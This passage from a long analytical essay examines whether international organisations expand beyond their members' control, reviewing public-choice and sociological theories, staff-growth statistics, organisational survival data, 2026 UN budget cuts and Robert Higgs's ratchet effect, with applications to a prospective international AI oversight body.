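The last link, between the delegates and the staff, is weakened because a government that pays to monitor the staff shares the savings with every other member. Suppose an audit would cost a government $200,000 and save the organisation $10 million. A member that pays 1 per cent of the budget would get back only $100,000, less than the audit cost, while a member that pays 22 per cent would get back $2.2 million. Control should therefore be strongest where one member pays a large share, and weaken as more members join and each one's share falls. A larger membership also means more governments to persuade before anyone can discipline the staff.

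Officials can use this freedom for mission creep. The political scientists Darren Hawkins and Wade Jacoby, whom Dreher and Lang cite, argue that staff read their mandate narrowly while an organisation is young and its members are watching, then reinterpret it later in steps too small to provoke a response. If this is right, a new AI body's restraint in its first few years would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. Staff may also look for money that member states do not control. Hawkins and Jacoby reported that UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, received about half its budget from sources other than governments.

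Governments sometimes intend control to be weak, however. A government that wants to protect human rights or attract investors may join an organisation because its successors will find the commitment hard to undo. Dreher and Lang cite evidence that membership of international organisations reduces political risk and increases foreign investment. A human rights court would do little to protect people if any government could overrule it. The long chain between voters and international officials leaves voters with little control, but more control would not necessarily make them better off.

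### Why governments might go along

Vaubel also argued that governments may want an international body because voters find it hard to follow what it does. One motive is collusion to avoid what economists call yardstick competition, in which voters judge a government partly by comparing their country with its neighbours. Suppose ten countries each design their own safety test for AI models. If one finds a cheap test that catches dangerous models, voters elsewhere can ask why their own government did not. If all ten adopt a common test and it turns out badly, no government looks worse than the others.

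Whether such an agreement counts as collusion depends on what competition would have produced. Governments competing for voters' approval might find better tests, but if they were competing to attract AI companies, they might drop the tests altogether, in which case the agreement would have protected the public.

The other motive is to shift blame. A government that wants to cut spending can borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and tell voters that the IMF insisted on the cuts. Several studies have found that IMF lending is higher after elections, when unpopular measures do the least electoral damage. Dreher and Lang treat this as support for the theory, but they also report another explanation, that governments dislike the stigma of an IMF loan and hope voters will forget it before the next election. Elsewhere in their review, they cite one of the same studies as evidence that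 lending rises before elections, which they attribute to governments wanting to spend more while campaigning. Because either pattern can be explained, the timing of loans is weak evidence that governments borrow to shift blame.

The incentive premise means something different when governments use an international organisation to collude or shift blame, because they are then serving their own ends and have not lost control of it. Voters may be no better off, but the remedy is different, since tighter government supervision would restrain only a secretariat that had escaped its members' control. It would do nothing about governments that hide behind a secretariat. Vaubel thought that international officials drove the expansion of their work. Mark Pollack, a political scientist who studies the EU, found that governments' own demands also determined how much they delegated.

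Other scholars in this tradition expect politicians to delegate when a policy's results are uncertain and when it requires expertise. AI policy has both features, yet governments have delegated almost nothing to a worldwide AI body. Governments may value control of the industry more than having someone else to blame, or there may not yet be enough blame to make delegation worthwhile.

### Officials who believe in their work

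The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore also expected international organisations to expand, but for a different reason. In *Rules for the World* (2004), they treated these organisations as bureaucracies, whose officials have authority because they apply impersonal rules and have expert knowledge. That authority lets officials define what counts as a problem and who is competent to solve it. They tend to find more of the problems they were trained to see, and they may expand their work in good faith.

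The IMF is one of their main cases. Governments founded it in 1944 to oversee a system of fixed exchange rates and to make short-term loans to countries that ran short of foreign currency. When that system collapsed in the early 1970s, the IMF lost much of its purpose, and its staff found new work in longer loans to poorer countries. Its loan conditions, which had mostly concerned exchange rates and monetary policy, spread to taxes, public spending and administration.

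In explaining the IMF's expansion, Barnett and Finnemore stressed how its staff reasoned. If a country runs short of foreign currency because its government overspends, and overspends because it cannot collect taxes, an economist who wants to end the shortage will want to reform the tax office. A public-choice scholar can instead explain the expansion by the staff's wish to keep their jobs. Because the expansion fits both explanations, it is not evidence for one over the other.

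Research on officials' beliefs partly supports the sociological account. Dreher and Lang report that almost half of 983 senior IMF staff had graduate degrees from a small group of highly ranked American economics departments. They also cite a finding that the IMF lent more to countries whose officials had professional backgrounds similar to its staff's. But Roman Häfliger and Simon Hug, two political scientists who surveyed international officials, found that length of service had no effect on the officials' values. Shared values within an organisation may therefore result more from whom it recruits than from the experience of working there.

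The two accounts imply different restraints. If officials expand an organisation for money and rank, governments can cap its budget. But if they expand it because they see more danger than outsiders do, a cap leaves that motive in place, and hiring people who disagree with one another might work better. Nobody has tested either account on an AI body. However, an AI safety inspectorate would probably attract people who already think advanced AI is dangerous, so a critic could expect it to expand without assuming its staff were greedy.

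### Counting the staff

If Vaubel is right that control weakens as members join, staff should grow faster than membership. To test this, Vaubel and colleagues collected yearly staff figures for 27 organisations between 1950 and 2001, including the World Bank and the Universal Postal Union. They left the Commonwealth, NATO and the European Free Trade Association out of the main analysis because their membership had grown little or not at all. The other 24 provided 817 observations, each covering one organisation in one year.

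In the average organisation, staff grew by 3.2 per cent a year and membership by 2.5 per cent. Between the first and last years on record, the combined staff of the 24 organisations grew from 29,463 to 73,660, a factor of 2.5, while the total number of memberships doubled. The number of officials per membership therefore rose from about 19 to 24. Most of the records begin in the 1960s or later.

The European Union accounts for almost half of the added staff. Without it, staff grew by a factor of 2.1 while memberships doubled, which leaves little excess growth to explain. The gap between staff and membership growth remains in the yearly averages, which give each organisation equal weight, and some of it comes from bodies that started very small. The secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, had 35 staff in 1953, and its successor, the WTO, had 368 in 2001.

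Vaubel and colleagues then estimated how staff numbers change with membership. Their main estimate was an elasticity of 1.36, meaning that a 1 per cent increase in membership goes with a 1.36 per cent increase in staff. This implies that an organisation whose membership doubles will have about 2.6 times as many staff. They found this especially telling because countries that join late tend to be small and should add less work than the founders did.

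The estimate of 1.36 may partly reflect the fact that staff and membership both rose over the period. Any two quantities that rise together will look connected, even if neither causes the other, as with a child's height and the price of bread. When the researchers allowed for the shared trend in various ways, the elasticity fell to about one or below.

| What the estimate allows for, besides differences between organisations and their tasks | Elasticity |
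| --- | --- |
| Nothing further | 1.36 |
| A smooth trend over time | 1.02 |
| Changes that affected all organisations in a given year | 0.92 |
| Staff numbers in the three previous years | 0.82 |
| Both yearly changes and previous staff numbers | 0.39 |

Vaubel and colleagues acknowledged that the elasticity of 1.36 might not be statistically significantly different from one. Even an elasticity above one would not prove weak control, because larger organisations need more coordination. Doubling a staff from 10 to 20 officials, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

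They also tested whether staff numbers are lower where one member pays a large share of the budget, as the audit example implies. The first test found the opposite, with more staff in organisations that had a larger top contributor. The researchers suspected that American supervision had tightened in the 1980s even as the American share of budgets fell. They then combined the US share with the party of the president, and found fewer staff when the share was large and the president was a Republican. This result held when they controlled for a general trend, but not when they controlled for changes common to all organisations in a given year. It deserves some caution because it appeared only after the simpler test had failed, but it does suggest that the largest payer's priorities matter as well as the size of its share.

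The main rival explanation for staff growth is that the organisations took on more tasks. Vaubel and colleagues had measures of output for four organisations, such as the number of IMF agreements or EU laws, and recorded a single change of task for four others. They treated the tasks of the remaining 16 as unchanged. Staff grew fastest in the sample at the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), by 6.9 per cent a year between 1986 and 2000. Wars in Yugoslavia and Rwanda drove millions of people from their homes in those years, but the estimates include no count of refugees.

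Vaubel's supporters could reply that officials lobby for new tasks, so adjusting for tasks would hide the behaviour they want to detect. That is reasonable for the IMF, whose staff went looking for new work, but much less convincing for work with refugees. Staff numbers cannot settle the matter because they don't show who proposed each new task.

### Why more staff is not more authority

Critics of supranational bodies fear their authority to give orders to governments, which even a perfect count of staff would not measure. UNHCR could hire 1,000 people to run camps without gaining any such authority, while a court with a few dozen employees may have it. In *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, Heldt and Schmidtke (2017) therefore divide an organisation's power into its tasks, the range of issues it deals with, and its staff and money.

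Heldt and Schmidtke's figures for six organisations show how far size and power can diverge. In 2015 the World Bank had more than 15,000 permanent staff and the WTO had 645. Yet a WTO ruling can lead to trade sanctions against a member, while the World Bank mainly influences countries that want its money. The WTO's responsibilities had grown much faster than its resources, and they concluded that it had become less powerful in individual tasks. Staff numbers at the IMF, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and the World Health Organization fell during part of the 2000s.

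States also appear to have given international organisations more authority while allowing their staff to grow more slowly. Vaubel and colleagues found that average staff growth dropped from 4.6 per cent a year before 1985 to 1.2 per cent afterwards. The GIGA scores for delegation and pooling were fairly flat until the mid-1980s and then began to rise. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but a theory in which officials seek larger budgets does not easily explain this pattern.

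Staff numbers still matter when an agency's authority depends on inspection. A treaty may entitle an agency to examine every large data centre, but an agency with 50 engineers will examine few of them. A cap on posts would therefore limit the power of an AI inspectorate, though it would hardly affect a body that only issued rules.

### Growth, decline and death

The GIGA scores, which show authority rising, start only in 1975. *Are international organisations in decline?* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2023) reviews data since 1945 on membership, staff, output and authority. It finds steady growth or stagnation on most measures and very little decline. Only 23 of 534 organisations ended up with fewer members than they started with, and only 20 had seen more than three withdrawals. By 2014, only a handful had less authority than before, and none had lost both delegated and pooled authority.

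Debre and Dijkstra did find a decline in attention. They counted how often leaders mentioned 34 organisations in their annual speeches to the UN General Assembly between 1970 and 2018. The share of speeches that mentioned them peaked in 1996 and later fell back to its Cold War level. They regard this as a single, imperfect sign that international organisations have become less central to world politics. The decline may not reassure critics, because if governments pay less attention to organisations that keep their authority, the staff have more room to act unobserved.

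Many international organisations have closed, though many public-choice scholars have assumed that closing one is nearly impossible. The economist Gottfried Haberler wrote in 1974 that such organisations "may change their names or lose their function but they never die". Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, followed 561 organisations that states created between 1815 and 2006, and found that 216 had ceased to exist by 2016. The death rate was highest in the 1930s and 1940s. Wars, depressions and the collapse of empires were leading causes, and organisations that were new, small or without a central structure were the most likely to die.

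In an earlier article, *Death of international organizations* (2020), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that worldwide organisations outlast regional ones and that technical and scientific bodies die less often than other kinds. If the same patterns hold for AI, a worldwide technical body would have a good chance of lasting if it got through its early decades, when organisations are most likely to die. Her figures cover only organisations that states founded directly. She cites a study of the years 1981 to 1992 in which bodies created by an existing organisation, as the UN's AI panel was, died at a higher rate.

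Large organisations are also more likely to survive than small ones. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, identified 153 major organisations, meaning those with a large membership, a strong institutional structure or at least 50 staff. Of these, 26 had ended, about one in six, compared with more than a third of all organisations. Haberler exaggerated, but he was closer to the truth about major organisations, which are the kind critics worry about.

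When major organisations do end, their work often continues elsewhere. Dijkstra and colleagues checked whether another institution had taken over each body's functions, structure or legal role, and whether any of its property, staff or other assets had gone to that institution. They found some continuity in 21 of the 26 cases. Other institutions fully replaced nine organisations and took over parts of 12. The remaining five, including the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, disappeared without a successor.

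The details mostly count against self-serving officials as the explanation, even though this looks like evidence for Haberler's view that organisations merely change their names. UNESCO took over the functions and archives of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which had promoted computing in developing countries, but refused to take its staff. The agreement that closed the International Institute of Agriculture in 1946 sent its library to the UN's new Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and required the institute to dismiss its employees. Some 200 League of Nations officials, however, went to work for the UN.

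Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that parts of dissolved organisations survive because governments still want to cooperate on the same problems. If officials' self-interest were the main reason, one would expect their jobs to survive at least as often as the organisations' functions. The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants less international regulation, since abolishing an AI agency might just move its powers to another one, although the move would be the governments' choice.

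### The cuts of 2026

Most of these datasets end before the current American retreat. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from 66 bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 non-UN bodies and 31 UN bodies. They include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports were a model for the UN's AI panel, as well as the International Renewable Energy Agency and the International Cotton Advisory Committee.

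The retreat is smaller than the number 66 suggests. For the UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". Some of them, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are parts of the UN's administration, and no state can join or leave them separately from the UN itself. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) cautions that the practical effect is hard to measure because the US government was already disengaging from some of the bodies.

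The order also fits poorly with the critics' worries about supranational power. Most of the listed bodies give advice, run programmes or hold meetings. The list omits the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the UN agencies that regulate aviation and shipping. Washington evidently did not choose which bodies to leave based on their authority, since it stayed in several that have more authority than most of those it left.

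The UN's budget shows more clearly what large members can do. The General Assembly set the regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than the year before, and the UN cut some 2,900 posts on 1 January, according to Navarro (2026), in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*. In July the Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget 10 per cent smaller than the previous one. For 2027 Secretary-General Guterres has proposed cutting a further $40.8 million, or 1.2 per cent, and more posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

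Guterres had asked for a deeper cut in 2026 than governments accepted. Navarro reports that he proposed cutting resources by 15 per cent and staffing by nearly 19 per cent. A simple model in which officials always seek larger budgets would predict that the Secretary-General would defend posts and governments would try to remove them. However, Guterres was under pressure to make cuts because the UN was running out of cash.

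By September, members owed the UN more than $6.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected American arrears alone to reach about $1.8 billion by the end of the year if Washington paid nothing more, as Xinhua reported in *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). A 75-year-old rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit members with any unspent money, even if it was unspent because members had never paid it. Governments agreed in June to suspend this practice for a four-year trial. Without the change, the UN would have had to give up $420 million from its regular budget in January 2027.

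In September a State Department spokesman told IANS that the US administration was pressing for further cuts of more than $1 billion to the UN budget and had identified 4,000 posts that could go (*US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts*, 2026). These cuts are still proposals.

None of this has taken legal authority away from the UN. The Security Council can still bind every member, and the General Assembly gave the UN's staff more work in 2025 by creating the AI panel. The cuts show that a secretariat cannot protect its budget from a member that pays a large share and is willing to stop paying. They are weak evidence of whether governments will reclaim powers they have already granted.

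### What powerful members allow

The evidence supports the premise's account of motives. Officials often gain when their organisation grows, some also sincerely believe it should do more, and ordinary voters have little chance of supervising them. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that officials can expand an organisation against the will of its most powerful members.

American policy in the 1980s provides the best historical test, because several organisations faced the same hostile government at once. The United States cut its contributions to the UN and some UN agencies from 1986, and stayed out of UNESCO, which it had already left, until 2002. UNESCO's staff fell from 3,171 in 1985 to 2,348 in 1999. That was slightly fewer than in 1963, although UNESCO's membership had grown by more than two-thirds since 1963. FAO also ended up with about as many staff as in 1963. Vaubel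 and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown across their sample to American influence, so their own study is evidence of how well a determined member can control an organisation.

That control did not affect every organisation equally. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which gets most of its income from fees paid by applicants for patents and trademarks, hired faster after 1985 than before. So did the Bank for International Settlements, which earns its income by banking for central banks. Staff growth at the IMF, which earns interest on its loans, did not slow. The World Bank also earns interest on its loans, but its staff growth fell from 8.4 to 1.4 per cent a year after a new president, Barber Conable, made large cuts in 1987. These few cases suggest that independent income helps an organisation to keep growing but does not guarantee growth.

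Studies of IMF loans show when staff control decisions and when member governments do. Dreher and Lang report that the political scientists Randall Stone and Mark Copelovitch found that loans carry more conditions when staff have more control over their design. Stone found that powerful members take over when their political interests are strong, and Copelovitch found that they do so when those interests agree. Stone called this "conditional delegation", in which staff decide routine cases and powerful governments intervene, often informally, in the cases they care about.

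Staff can still gain influence through details that governments neglect. In 1989 the World Bank made lending from its fund for the poorest countries depend more heavily on scores that its staff gave to each country's policies. Kevin Morrison, a political scientist whose work Dreher and Lang describe, found that this shifted decisions from governments to staff. The board representing those governments did not formally discuss the scoring system until the early 2000s. A body that rates the safety of AI models could gain influence in the same way if governments tied permits or contracts to its ratings and then stopped examining how it produced them.

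The World Bank case also shows that reducing government control can reduce favouritism. Before the reform, countries with a seat on the board received more money from the fund. Morrison found that this advantage shrank and eventually disappeared once the staff's scores counted for more. Poor countries without a seat had reason to welcome the change, though people who object to unelected officials on principle may still dislike it.

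For AI, conditional delegation implies that officials would have the most freedom in technical matters that Washington and Beijing consider unimportant. The two governments are unlikely to see the size and location of the most powerful models that way. An AI secretariat could grow with the support of either government, or perhaps despite a small member's objections, but the record gives little reason to think it could override both.

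Funding rules would affect how closely members supervised WAICO's staff. WAICO is borrowing its scale of dues from the Universal Postal Union, whose largest contributor paid only 6 per cent of the budget in 2000. On Vaubel's theory, spreading the cost so widely gives each member little reason to supervise the staff. China probably has a separate reason to do so as founder and host, so the small members that joined to obtain technology would be the least able to control the secretariat.

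## The ratchet effect in national governments

Powerful members can usually restrain an international body in ordinary times, so the critics' case depends heavily on what happens in an emergency. Their premises about crisis and persistence come from a theory about national governments, which the American economist Robert Higgs set out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987, reissued in 2012). Higgs argued that the two world wars and the Great Depression each left the US government with powers it would not otherwise have had.

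### The five stages

Higgs divided each episode into five stages. Government first grows at its normal rate. When an emergency comes, it expands suddenly, and then it stays near its peak while the emergency lasts. In the fourth stage it retreats, but only partly, and in the fifth it returns to normal growth. Coyne (2024) explains in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* that the ratchet is the gap between where government ends up and where it would have been without the crisis.

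Suppose three countries each spend $120 billion a year when a war begins, and spending in each has been rising by $2 billion a year. The war raises annual spending in all three to $200 billion and ends after five years.

| Spending in billions of dollars | Start of war | Peak | 10 years after start | 20 years after start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old trend without a war | 120 | None | 140 | 160 |
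| Country A | 120 | 200 | 140 | 160 |
| Country B | 120 | 200 | 155 | 160 |
| Country C | 120 | 200 | 155 | 175 |

All three countries spend more after the war than before it, but only Country C has a ratchet, of $15 billion. Country A has returned to its old trend. In Country B, the war's effect lasted more than a decade and then faded, so it doesn't meet Higgs's requirement that the gap last indefinitely, or at least until the next crisis.

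Researchers cannot observe how government would have grown without a crisis, so they estimate it, usually by extending the earlier growth rate. Higgs thought this method could understate a crisis's effect, because peacetime growth might have slowed if war had not accustomed people to high taxes. The method could also overstate the effect if voters were about to demand more from government anyway.

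Higgs cared more about the scope of government, meaning the range of its powers, than about its spending. Hiring more soldiers raises spending without giving the government a new power, but introducing conscription expands its scope. Scope and spending can also grow at different times. The Social Security Act of 1935 made the US government responsible for old-age pensions, but the system had no major effect on federal spending for two decades, as Higgs noted in Econlib's *Government Growth*. By conventional measures the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, and Higgs thought these figures understated its growth.

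### Why governments take new powers and keep some of them

Governments could often buy what they need in an emergency, but Higgs argues that they give orders instead because orders hide costs. Suppose an army needs a million soldiers and would have to pay $50,000 each to attract enough volunteers. Taxpayers would see a bill for $50 billion. If the government drafts the soldiers and pays them $20,000 each, the budget shows $20 billion, and the soldiers go without the other $30 billion. Price controls and compulsory orders for raw materials hide costs in much the same way. Officials also have more freedom in a crisis, because the public wants quick action and few outsiders know enough to object.

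Concealing the cost is a plausible reason for a draft, but probably not the only one. Some people support conscription because they think rich and poor should share the danger, and would support it even if they knew the full cost.

Higgs gave several reasons why the later retreat is incomplete. One is that a legal precedent set in one emergency can help justify government action in another. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld a law that Congress had passed to avert a national rail strike, and in 1934 it drew on that ruling when it allowed Minnesota to delay mortgage foreclosures during the Depression.

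Agencies and their clients also outlive emergencies. During the Second World War, 100 firms received two-thirds of American war business, and defence contractors became a strong lobby in the Cold War. Higgs accepted that such groups defend their benefits, but he thought this explained too little, because an ambitious politician could win votes by attacking a wasteful programme unless most voters tolerated it.

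He therefore gave most weight to changed beliefs. People who have lived through wartime controls remember that elections still took place and churches stayed open, so earlier warnings about tyranny look exaggerated. Officials also get better at running the controls, which makes the controls less irritating. Coyne adds that even a partial retreat can have this effect, because people who see some controls disappear worry less about the next set. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both surrendered and retained powers can then count as evidence for it.

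Beliefs also determine whether a crisis expands government at all. In the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18 per cent and jobless men marched on Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused it, kept the gold standard and opposed an income tax, because he thought the Constitution left relief to local governments and charity. Higgs uses this case to show that an emergency expands government only if the public, or at least an elite, favours government action. This condition is useful only if researchers can measure those beliefs before the crisis, because beliefs inferred from the outcome can be made to explain any result.

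### What lapsed and what stayed

In each of Higgs's three main American cases, some powers lapsed and others lasted. The federal government took over the railways in the First World War and returned them to their owners in 1920. But the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let the president restrict dealings in gold and foreign currency, remained law. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the banks, the first of several steps that took the United States off the gold standard.

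During the Depression, the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write codes that limited competition. The Supreme Court struck the act down in 1935, and the codes ended. The act had also guaranteed workers the right to form unions and bargain collectively, as a federal labour board had done in 1918. Within months of the ruling, Congress put that guarantee into a new law, which is still in force.

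In April 1943 a presidential order put virtually all American wages and prices under federal control. Most of these controls were gone by the end of 1946, although New York City's rent controls date from the war. Congress kept the income tax it had extended to most workers. *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024) puts federal tax revenue at 9.8 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a country's yearly output) in 1941, 17.3 per cent in 1943 and 14.7 per cent in 1946.

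The most intrusive controls, over railways and prices, were among the first to end. Union rights benefited millions of people, and the wartime tax system later paid for programmes that many voters wanted. The power over gold had no such support, and may have survived because hardly anyone had a reason to repeal it. A forgotten emergency clause in an international treaty could last for the same reason, even if no official tried to keep it.

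### The earlier displacement effect

Before Higgs, the British economists Peacock and Wiseman (1961) had connected wars with lasting growth in government. In *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories*, they described a pattern of "displacement" in British public spending. They argued that governments can normally spend only as much as taxpayers will tolerate, and that a war raises this limit. When the war ends, people have become used to the higher taxes, and the government can spend the money on social needs it previously could not afford to meet.

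Both theories predict a higher level after the crisis than before it. Peacock and Wiseman sought to explain spending, and their mechanism requires only a tax system and a public with unmet wants. Higgs sought to explain the scope of government and gave officials a larger part in shaping what the public came to accept. In 1969, the economist Richard Musgrave checked the displacement effect against several countries' records. According to the survey *Public Expenditure*, the effect appeared to operate briefly in Britain and West Germany after both world wars and less strongly in the United States, the country on which Higgs later based his theory.

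### Statistical tests

Later tests using spending data have mostly gone against the ratchet effect. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American data since 1800 and found apparent ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. He then allowed for war-related spending and for how closely each year's budget tends to resemble the last, which can make a slow decline look like a permanent increase. Only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression remained clear, and both occurred close to the time of a large rise in the trend growth rate early in the twentieth century. Holcombe concluded that this change in trend was what needed explaining.

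In *Federal Government Growth Before the New Deal* (1997), Holcombe traced modern federal growth to the Progressive Era, the period of reform before the First World War. Higgs also considers that era important, because business leaders and intellectuals came to favour an active government and Congress created the income tax and the Federal Reserve. They agree on much of the chronology but disagree about whether government would have grown nearly as much without the wars, which spending data alone cannot settle.

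The evidence on the Second World War depends on which years a researcher includes. The economists Roel Beetsma, Alex Cukierman and Massimo Giuliodori reported in 2016 that the war had produced a ratchet in federal transfers, such as pensions and benefits, because post-war cuts in defence spending had raised transfers by more than the wartime build-up had lowered them. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2025), in *The Fiscal Legacy of War*, retested this with data from 1931 to 2002 and at first got the same result. When defence spending fell by 1 per cent of GDP, transfers rose by about 0.11 per cent of GDP, while increases had no clear effect.

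Granese and his colleagues then let the effect differ between years of fast and slow economic growth. They found no ratchet over the full period, but they did find one when they left out 1931 to 1936. They concluded that it was real and strongest in booms, when a defence cut of 1 per cent of GDP went with a rise in transfers of about 0.2 per cent. The finding is fragile because it depends on leaving out six years of the Depression. It also suggests that postwar prosperity caused some of the government growth that Higgs attributed to crisis.

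Studies of other countries also offer little support for a general ratchet in spending. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long–Run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2011) traces spending in Britain and Sweden from the early nineteenth century. It finds some evidence of a ratchet in Britain, especially after the Second World War, but concludes that ratchets do not generally explain why spending grew. *Crises and Government* (Young and Bologna, 2016) examines financial and currency crises in 70 countries between 1966 and 2010. Most of the effects on the size and scope of government were too small to distinguish from chance, and inflation and currency crises were even followed by less regulation over the next ten years.

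Wars seem to have a more lasting effect on regulation. O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, studied all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that they permanently expanded the scope of regulation without systematically changing the size of government. Of these results, this one supports Higgs most, because he said scope was what mattered. Findings by the economists Bjørnskov and Rode also support him on the role of beliefs. They found that in 68 countries between 1975 and 2010, a government's response to an economic crisis depended on its ideology, and that centrist and left-wing governments intervened more.

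Higgs has long complained that economists test his theory on spending alone. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he cites the lawyers and academics who served in Washington during the Second World War. They went home with contacts and a taste for power, and many later directed American foreign policy. Budget data would not show this. His example is a fair reply to studies of spending, but to test a theory that relies on such legacies, historians would need to compare them with what happened in countries or periods without a crisis, and Higgs's detailed cases come from one country.

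### Sweden and the wishes of voters

The economist Tyler Cowen used Sweden to challenge that choice of cases. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Cowen also pointed out that many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and that many grew considerably in the 1970s after a prosperous and relatively calm decade.

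Bryan Caplan, another economist, wrote on Econlib (2014) that the Swedish example had turned him against Higgs's theory until he saw Sweden's budget figures. During the Second World War, government's share of the economy rose by 25 percentage points in Sweden, compared with 35 in the United States. Although neutral, Sweden had also gone through the crisis, because it had armed itself to stay out of the fighting. Cowen replied that this weakened Higgs's case further, since Swedish spending returned to its long-run trend afterwards. Caplan thought the trend itself had steepened in the 1930s. Both were using the same graph, and the answer depended on where each drew the trend line, which cannot be observed.

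Higgs joined the discussion to complain that people were criticising claims he had never made. His model includes growth before the crisis begins, and he had not said that all growth comes from crises. Sweden therefore does not refute him, but it shows that a country can develop a large government even when war seems to have mattered little.

Another objection is that voters may have wanted much of the growth. Beetsma and his co-authors argue that the Depression had already made the typical American voter want more redistribution, but leaders in Congress held it back. The war then gave the government a far more effective tax system, and when defence spending fell, some of the money went to programmes voters had wanted. If so, the war removed an obstacle to majority rule. A libertarian can reply that a majority is not entitled to everything it wants, and Higgs would add that wartime governments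 had used propaganda to encourage those wants. Neither reply supports the narrower claim that officials kept their powers because voters could not stop them.

### Crises that come from inside the process

In 2025 *The Independent Review*, the journal that Higgs founded, published a symposium on his theory. In the introduction, *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, Hall and Yonk (2025) report that federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. The American population more than doubled in that time, so there are now fewer federal employees per person. State and local governments, which run the schools and most police forces, grew much faster than the federal government, which fought the wars. But the *Federal Register*, which prints federal rules and notices, grew from about 9,500 pages a year to more than 90,000, a rough sign that the federal government's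 scope widened.

Two of the papers concern threats that follow or reinforce one another. Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue that fear of Nazi Germany led the United States to build nuclear weapons, and that fear of a nuclear Soviet Union then led it to build many more. They use changes in ideology to explain why the arsenal began to shrink in the mid-1960s, so they do not treat the ratchet as irreversible. Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm describe a ratchet between two countries. When the United States expands its powers to counter China, China treats the expansion as a crisis and responds in kind. This gives the United States a new reason to expand, and neither government gets the calm period in which its powers would normally recede.

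Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March apply the theory to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development. They note that the federal government kept paying for vaccine production after the emergency ended, although far fewer people were being vaccinated. This is weak evidence of a ratchet so far, because the virus still circulates and governments buy other vaccines in normal times. Denkyirah and March also put a question mark in their title.

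The economist Mikayla Novak makes the largest change to the theory. Higgs's diagram starts with a crisis that arrives from outside the political system. In *Endogenous Ratcheting* (2025), Novak argues that people inside the system help to produce crises and then use them to justify a larger government. These people combine self-interest with moral argument. For example, a company that gained a subsidy during an emergency may defend it as a matter of national safety, and may sincerely believe this. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs had already described opportunists inside and outside government who act at each stage of the ratchet, but Novak argues that they also help to cause the emergency.

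If Novak is right, many of the statistical tests have a problem, because they usually treat a war or a crash as an outside event and measure what government does next. When officials and interest groups helped cause the event, its consequences are hard to separate from whatever they were already doing. Her argument may also lead critics of regulation to assume that every crisis is invented. But people can exaggerate a real danger, and an alarm can be justified even if someone profits from it.

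### Without taxes, police or courts

The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen has extended the ratchet to international organisations, but several of its mechanisms depend on features of states that most international bodies lack, most clearly taxation. Peacock and Wiseman's effect works because wartime taxes keep bringing in money after the war. An international secretariat that lives on dues has no such income, and its members can cut their payments as soon as they stop being afraid. The mechanism could apply to bodies that earn their own money, such as the IMF.

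A body with no police also cannot impose conscription or price controls. It would need a national government to seize a data centre or draft an engineer on its behalf. It can still conceal costs in a milder way, because writing a safety standard costs it almost nothing, while companies and their customers pay to comply and that expense appears in no international budget.

Precedent is weaker where no court can build on it. Most international bodies have no equivalent of the US Supreme Court, which in 1934 drew on its 1917 railway ruling to uphold Minnesota's mortgage law. The European Union, with its own court, is the main exception. Elsewhere, staff and diplomats may still cite what the organisation did last time, but a government that disagrees can often ignore them.

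An international emergency programme would probably also change beliefs differently from a national one. Americans experienced rationing and the draft at first hand, and Higgs thought this changed what they would accept. Few people deal directly with an international secretariat, so the main change would be among the officials and diplomats who ran the programme together, much like the wartime generation in Washington. They might have more influence than the public over the next response.

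An international body could in one respect be harder to cut back than a national agency. A legislature can repeal an emergency law by majority vote, but changing a treaty may require the consent of every party. A single government that benefits from an emergency power could then block its removal. Dissatisfied members can leave or stop paying, which American citizens who objected to the draft or the income tax could not lawfully do, but the rule would still bind the members that remain.

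## What international bodies gained and gave back after past crises

Some international bodies have taken large new powers during an emergency, even without police or taxes of their own. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, calls such an episode an authority leap and compares it to a national state of emergency. The organisation's leaders take on another institution's work, as when a body meant to enforce rules starts to write them. They also override rights that protected the states or people under them, and defend both steps by saying that the danger leaves no choice.

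An authority leap, unlike mission creep, happens in public, and sometimes it has to. The European Central Bank (ECB) began buying the bonds of indebted governments in 2010 to calm investors, so it needed them to know about the purchases.

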